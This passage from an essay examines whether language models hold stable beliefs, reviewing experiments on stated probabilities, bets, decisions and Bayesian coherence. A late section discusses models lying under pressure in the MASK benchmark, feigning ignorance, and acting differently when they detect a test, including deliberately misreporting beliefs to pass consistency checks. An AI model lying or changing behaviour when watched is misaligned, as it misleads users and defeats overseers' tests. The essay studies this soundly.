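For the second pair, Beckmann and Butlin consider Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. People usually say that one man survived with a new personality, partly because he kept his memories. Aura can likewise draw on states that the model stored while it was acting as the assistant, which favours counting one believer who has changed. However, the assistant and Aura each have fairly coherent beliefs that don't fit together across the whole conversation, which favours counting two. They leave the question open.

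Dividing believers finely enough would make it impossible for their beliefs to be unstable. Congdon suggests that threads, if they exist, each last for only a single token, in which case no believer would last long enough to contradict itself. Treating every new prompt as a new believer would have nearly the same result. This is like saying the woman has a separate disposition for every second at which her friend might ask for her price.

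The constitutive claim prevents this, because it concerns what a believer would do as well as what it does. An experimenter can copy a conversation and continue each copy differently, asking for a price in one, a packing list in another and a plain prediction in a third. All the copies start from the same state, so their answers show what a single instance was disposed to do at the moment of copying. Using many copies for each question averages out the randomness in picking tokens. Davidson and Carlsmith could not copy their subjects, whose earlier choices affected their later ones. If the prices, lists and predictions each followed a different irrelevant cue, the instance, like the woman in the scattered umbrella case, would have no belief about rain.

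## How consistent are language models' answers and bets?

In a large experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked a language model different questions about the same case in separate conversations. They tested whether an observer who had seen some of the model's answers could predict the others by attributing a single degree of belief to the model. If models were like the woman in the scattered umbrella case, the predictions would fail.

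Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads a description of a social science survey experiment, and the unknown is whether one condition produced a higher average than the other. Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions about each case to nine models, ranging from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Three of the questions are about how likely the unknown is to be true, and one of those asks for a numerical probability. The other thirteen ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

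### One decision in three forms

Twelve of the decisions belong to sets of three that differ in wording but should have the same answer. Suppose the patient's chance of having the disease is *p*. Here is one of the sets:

- The model should screen the patient if *p* is at least 33.3%.
- Failing to screen a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. Not screening has an expected cost of 2*p* and screening has one of 1 − *p*, so screening is better when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/3.
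- The model can accept a bet that gains 2 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point otherwise. The bet is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive when *p* > 1/3.

A model that puts the patient's chance at 40% should answer yes to all three, and one that puts it at 25% should answer no. The other sets replace the 2 with 4, 9 or 19, which lowers the threshold to 20%, 10% or 5%.

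### A hidden degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder assume that a hidden degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind a model's answers about each case. This assumption alone is compatible with any answers, because a single number with enough digits could encode any list of them. So they add three conditions: the answers must be independent of one another given *z*, a higher *z* must make a yes more likely for every decision, and the stated probability must equal *z* on average.

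The odds of something with probability *x* are *x*/(1 − *x*). If τ is the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer yes and no, their formula is

odds of a yes = (odds of *z* / odds of τ)ᵝ,

where β is a positive number that measures how sharply the model responds to the threshold. Suppose τ is 1/3. If β is 4, the model answers yes 76% of the time when *z* is 0.4 and 16% of the time when *z* is 0.25. If β is 0.5, those figures are 54% and 45%, so its answers tell an observer very little about *z*. Smolin and Wilder estimated τ and β for each decision from some of the cases and tested their predictions on others.

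They worked out *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. When two cases had different answers, the predictions for the most capable models put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Allowing two hidden numbers, or a more flexible relation between *z* and the answers, made no detectable improvement.

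Predicting answers to a kind of question left out of the fitting is harder. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three forms of question, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted answers to the third. This worked well for the most capable models, even when they also left the whole domain out of the fitting. This matters because people who attribute a belief to someone expect to be able to say what she would do if offered a bet, even if they have never seen her bet.

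For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so an observer can more or less find out such a model's degree of belief by asking for it. For weak models, the stated probability was much less useful.

There are two reasons for some caution. Twelve of the decisions have thresholds of one third or less, so a model that follows its instructions would make the same choices in them whether its belief was 0.5 or 0.9. Smolin and Wilder also kept only the cases where they could read all 16 answers, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

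### Framing effects in weaker models

The fitted thresholds show whether a model acts on the numbers in its instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three forms of the question. Weaker models' thresholds depended on the form and were often higher for bets.

Suppose a model states a probability of 60% and declines a bet at 2:1. The bet is worth 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 points, so the model seems to contradict itself. But if it regularly accepts 2:1 bets only when it puts the chance above 65%, an observer who knows this can still predict what it will do. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief that they don't hold directly as probabilities. As Zynda pointed out, one can put degrees of belief on a different scale and adjust the decision rule to match. A dislike of risk would also explain the higher threshold, just as a dislike of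 gambling might explain why the woman with the umbrella declined her friend's bet.

This is like the mild umbrella case, where the only effect of blue paper is to lower the woman's price. The form of the question shifts a weaker model's threshold, but its answers still rise and fall with the same hidden number.

### Different reasoning, different answers

Every question about a patient includes the same profile, so the model's answers might agree only because an elderly diabetic always gets a high figure and a healthy young person a low one. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's opinion of a single patient differs between conversations. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain without asking them for a number. They sampled five passages of reasoning for each case, then continued each passage five times with a request for a probability.

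Differences between passages of reasoning accounted for about half the variance in answers within a case. This would happen, for example, if the average answers after different passages had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the answers after any one passage also had a standard deviation of 10 points around their average.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked the model all 16 questions after each passage. Answers that followed the same passage generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different passages about the same case. So when the reasoning makes a patient look sicker, the stated probability and the decisions tend to shift together. This is similar to the woman whose whole opinion about rain changes between the white kitchen and the blue study, except that a passage of reasoning, unlike a change of room, usually mentions things that bear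 on the question. An instance seems to form its opinion partly by chance and then act on it. Even answers after different passages predicted one another to some extent, so instances of one model have a good deal in common.

Models' answers about themselves may be less consistent than their answers about patients. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* describes ten models that had to choose between replies expressing beliefs such as being worthless or being capable. Before training, six of the ten changed which belief they chose most often when the system prompt (the company's standing instructions) changed. No single belief dominated any model's choices, so the models may not have had a settled belief for the instructions to change.

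### Do actions reveal more than the stated probability?

A stated probability can predict a model's decisions well and still leave out something that influences them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test for this with medical cases about heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They asked a model for the probability of a condition in one context window, and in a separate one asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to judge. A person who has just stated a probability may feel she has to act accordingly, but a model in a fresh context has no record of the earlier question, so it can't influence the action.

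Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test checks whether a model's action helps predict the patient's health once the stated probability is known. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. It diagnoses 40 of the patients, of whom 18 are ill, and clears the other 60, of whom 12 are ill. Then 45% of the diagnosed patients are ill but only 20% of the cleared ones, so the model fails the test, because it must have responded to something that its figure of 30% didn't express. A model that reported and acted at random would pass, so they add a monotonicity test, which requires that as the stated probability rises, the model shifts towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

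Neither test assumes anything about how the model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms. A cautious doctor might diagnose at a 10% probability of illness and a bold one at 60%, but if two patients look equally likely to be ill, neither doctor can pick out the one who really is, so the sufficiency test applies to both. For the monotonicity test, Yamin and colleagues look for any set of utilities that would fit the actions, and the model fails only if there is none. But they assume that the model's utilities depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill. If it could also like diagnosing old people for its own sake, its desires could explain any pattern of actions, which is the problem Stalnaker raised for Lewis's interpreter.

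They tested two versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout in each of the four settings. All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the sufficiency test, but the failures were often small. Knowing the action reduced the error in predicting illness by 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. Nine combinations clearly passed the monotonicity test, six may have passed only a weaker version of it, and one failed.

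Yamin and colleagues describe a failure of sufficiency as a sign that the agent must "know more than they say", but this may not follow, because the separate contexts that prevent contamination also mean that one instance's report is compared with another instance's action. Suppose that half the patients have a 40% risk and half have a 20% risk, and that each instance identifies a patient's group correctly 80% of the time. An instance that puts a patient in the high-risk group should report 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%. If a second instance judges the same patients independently, 39% of those it also puts in the high-risk group will be ill, compared with 30% of the others. The second instance's diagnoses would add information to the first's reports even though each instance reported exactly what it believed. This could account for some of the failures, since a model's opinion depends so much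 on the reasoning it happens to produce. Averaging each patient's probability over many contexts before running the test would show how many.

### Bets against stated confidence

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps between what models state and what they do. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They obtained each model's confidence, then gave it the market's probability and $100, and told it to bet according to its own estimate.

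If a model's goal is to maximise its expected winnings, it should stake everything on whichever side it thinks is underpriced. If its goal is to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should stake a fraction

(*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

on a yes, where *p* is its own probability and *m* is the market's, provided *p* is higher. With *p* = 0.554 and *m* = 0.454, this comes to $18.30. The models mostly knew how to do this. When the question was whether a fair coin would land heads, and the market gave 25% or 75%, every model except Gemma 2 bet on the right side each time.

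On the real questions, each model bet on the side its stated confidence favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. The market's price appeared in the betting prompt but not in the paper's quoted example of a confidence prompt, so a model might have changed its estimate when it saw the price. But if the estimate moved only part of the way towards the price, it would still be on the same side of the price, so the model should bet less rather than switch sides.

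Estimates that vary between contexts could explain some of the switches. If a model's estimates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, two independent estimates will fall on opposite sides of a price of 0.454 about 44% of the time, but on opposite sides of a price of 0.3 only about 4% of the time. But Pal and colleagues also report a correlation of around 90% between the sides each model took under the two goals, and estimates that varied this way would have made those bets disagree too. The models seem to have responded fairly steadily when asked for confidence and when asked for a bet, but the two responses often conflicted. People do something similar when they reliably choose one ticket over another but reliably put a higher price on the one they rejected.

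Some of the conflict may come from how the team measured confidence. In one method, they asked the model to answer T or F and took the probability of the token "T" as its confidence. A model whose credence is 0.6 could sensibly answer "T" every time, so the token's probability may be far above its credence. Still, asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave an even lower consistency score on average across their experiments.

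They found milder inconsistencies in other tests. Models answering 400 trivia questions could use a search tool that gave reliable answers. Most used it somewhat more when their confidence was low, but some models' use of it was unrelated to their confidence. When the team told models that their answers were wrong, GPT-4o conceded mainly on answers it had little confidence in, but Gemini 2.5 Pro showed this pattern much less reliably. When the team had three open models state their confidence at the end of each answer, the models' reactions to challenges matched their confidence better on one of two measures.

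*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap when models can decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining earns nothing, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. A model that answers at 70% confidence scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points on average. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering when the penalties were high.

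### Probabilities that break the rules

A model could act on its stated probabilities even if they were inconsistent with each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures this incoherence in stock-market forecasts by the profit someone could guarantee with a Dutch book against the model. Researchers can calculate that profit without waiting for the market to close. Models differed more in coherence than in accuracy.

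Coherence also depends on whether the answers come from one conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from different conversations often break the rules of probability, but that stronger models are mostly coherent within a single dialogue. We would expect this if each instance forms its own opinion, but a model may also make its later figures fit the earlier ones it can see. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that even when a model answers the same question several times in a row, its probabilities drift in the early answers, although it has learned nothing new.

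Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a credence on new evidence. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compare several ways for models to take in evidence and measure how far each departs from the theorem. Some give nearly Bayesian results, while others seem to follow a rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rule of thumb often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, so correct reasoning from it leads to mistakes.

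Karl's forecaster shows how this can happen. It rains on 40% of days, and the forecaster predicts rain before 90% of wet days and 15% of dry ones, so the chance of rain after he predicts it is 0.8. Suppose a model wrongly assumes that he predicts rain before 60% of dry days. By Bayes' theorem, it should put the chance at 0.36/(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.5. If it instead simply trusts forecasters and gives 0.75, its answer is inconsistent with its own assumption but closer to the true value of 0.8. So a model's opinion after a forecast may be a poor guide to what it assumes about the forecaster.

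*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) presents evidence that larger and more capable models follow the theorem more closely, at least before fine-tuning.

### Why do the results differ?

The disagreement comes partly from which models the researchers tested. Pal and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models were harder to predict. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, models that did better at a task tended to be more consistent at it, but well-calibrated models, whose 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time, were hardly more consistent than others. These correlations are rough because they come from only seven models.

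The tasks also differ. A patient's profile gives the model the evidence every time. When someone asks whether an AI company will earn $100 billion in 2027, the model has to come up with the relevant facts itself, and it may come up with different ones in each conversation.

The standards differ most of all. Here are three imaginary models that each meet some of them.

| | One hidden number predicts its answers | Its actions add nothing to its stated probability | Its bets fit its stated probability | Its probabilities obey the rules |
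|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 2:1 bets only when it puts the chance above 50% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rounds the probability it states to the nearest 10%, but acts on the exact figure | Yes | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Gives 60% to illness and 60% to good health, and bets on illness at 60% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three count as believers by Smolin and Wilder's standard, and each fails one of the others. The rounding model fails the sufficiency test because it states 30% for patients at both 31% and 34% but accepts a 2:1 bet only on those at 34%. Yamin and colleagues' own results show that a model can do well by one standard without doing well by another. Their models often broke the rules of probability, and the ones that did well on the tests of action didn't necessarily break them less.

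Interpretationists mainly need the first column, since they attribute beliefs in order to predict behaviour. Someone who wants to trade on a model's forecasts needs the third and fourth columns.

### Lies and elicited beliefs

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so a test of honesty has to find out what a model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) elicit a model's belief, pressure the model to state something else, and count a contradiction as a lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied when pressured. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark has over 1,500 examples in six categories. In one category, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to mislead the user. For these examples, the researchers don't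 elicit a belief but assume that the model believes what it has read.

If the elicited belief is unstable, the test can give false positives for lying. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, with or without pressure. Its neutral answer and its answer under pressure will contradict each other 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and the test would count each contradiction as a lie. Researchers can measure this baseline inconsistency by asking the neutral question twice. If the two neutral answers conflict in 32% of cases, but answers under pressure conflict with neutral ones in 60%, the pressure is having an effect.

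When a model under pressure contradicts its elicited belief, it could be lying, or its belief could have changed. Suppose a model's elicited belief is that a heater overheats, and a prompt urges it to tell customers that the heater is safe. After it does, the researcher can ask it where staff should put the heater in a storeroom. If it advises keeping the heater away from cardboard, it still treats the heater as dangerous, and its statement to the customers looks like a lie. If it has no objection to storing the heater near cardboard, the pressure may have changed its belief. Smolin and Wilder's results support using decisions as a check in this way, at least for capable models answering neutral questions, but they didn't test models under pressure to mislead.

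A model can also say it doesn't know the answer to a question it can answer correctly. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* compares models trained on reactions that express a belief that they are incapable with models trained on the opposite. The first group replied "I don't know" to factual questions they could get right roughly three to six times as often as the second. A researcher who took these replies at face value would conclude that the models had no belief about the answer to lie about.

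A model that behaves differently when it believes it is being tested is even harder to judge. Its probabilities and decisions might all agree during the test, while elsewhere it acts on a different opinion. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass both of their tests. Passing means only that, on the cases tested, the model is indistinguishable from some roughly rational agent who believes what the model reports.

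Signs of a test may affect what the model has at stake, so they are not an irrelevant cue in the sense of the instability argument. If the model's answers change with them, it may still have beliefs. An interpreter might attribute to it a steady belief about the heater and another belief that someone is watching. He can discover this only by comparing conversations with and without signs of a test, and many experiments have them throughout. Pal and colleagues' betting prompt, for instance, states that the exercise is for research and that no real money is involved. Someone could delete that sentence from half the copies and see whether the bets change.

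### What single decisions leave open

Smolin and Wilder studied only decisions that a model makes in one step, and left longer tasks for future work. In one-step decisions, it is hard to tell whether a belief guides the decision or the model reports the belief because it has already decided, since the stated probability and the decision will agree either way.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence depends more on how committed it is to its answer than on whether the answer is right. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, followed models as they reasoned about moves in simple grid worlds described in text. The models' reported uncertainty fell as they got close to committing to a move, but particular changes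 in belief didn't consistently explain why they came to prefer one move to another.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything. A hospital spreadsheet could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease, print it and recommend screening above any threshold the doctor enters. It would answer the medical questions more consistently than any language model and pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, yet few people would say it believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist can reply that the spreadsheet is like ELIZA, since its formula already explains what it does, and that it couldn't also vote in a game of Werewolf. The interpretationist's case that a model has beliefs therefore depends on how many different behaviours a single attribution explains, and a yes-or-no answer about one patient is a very small part of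 them.
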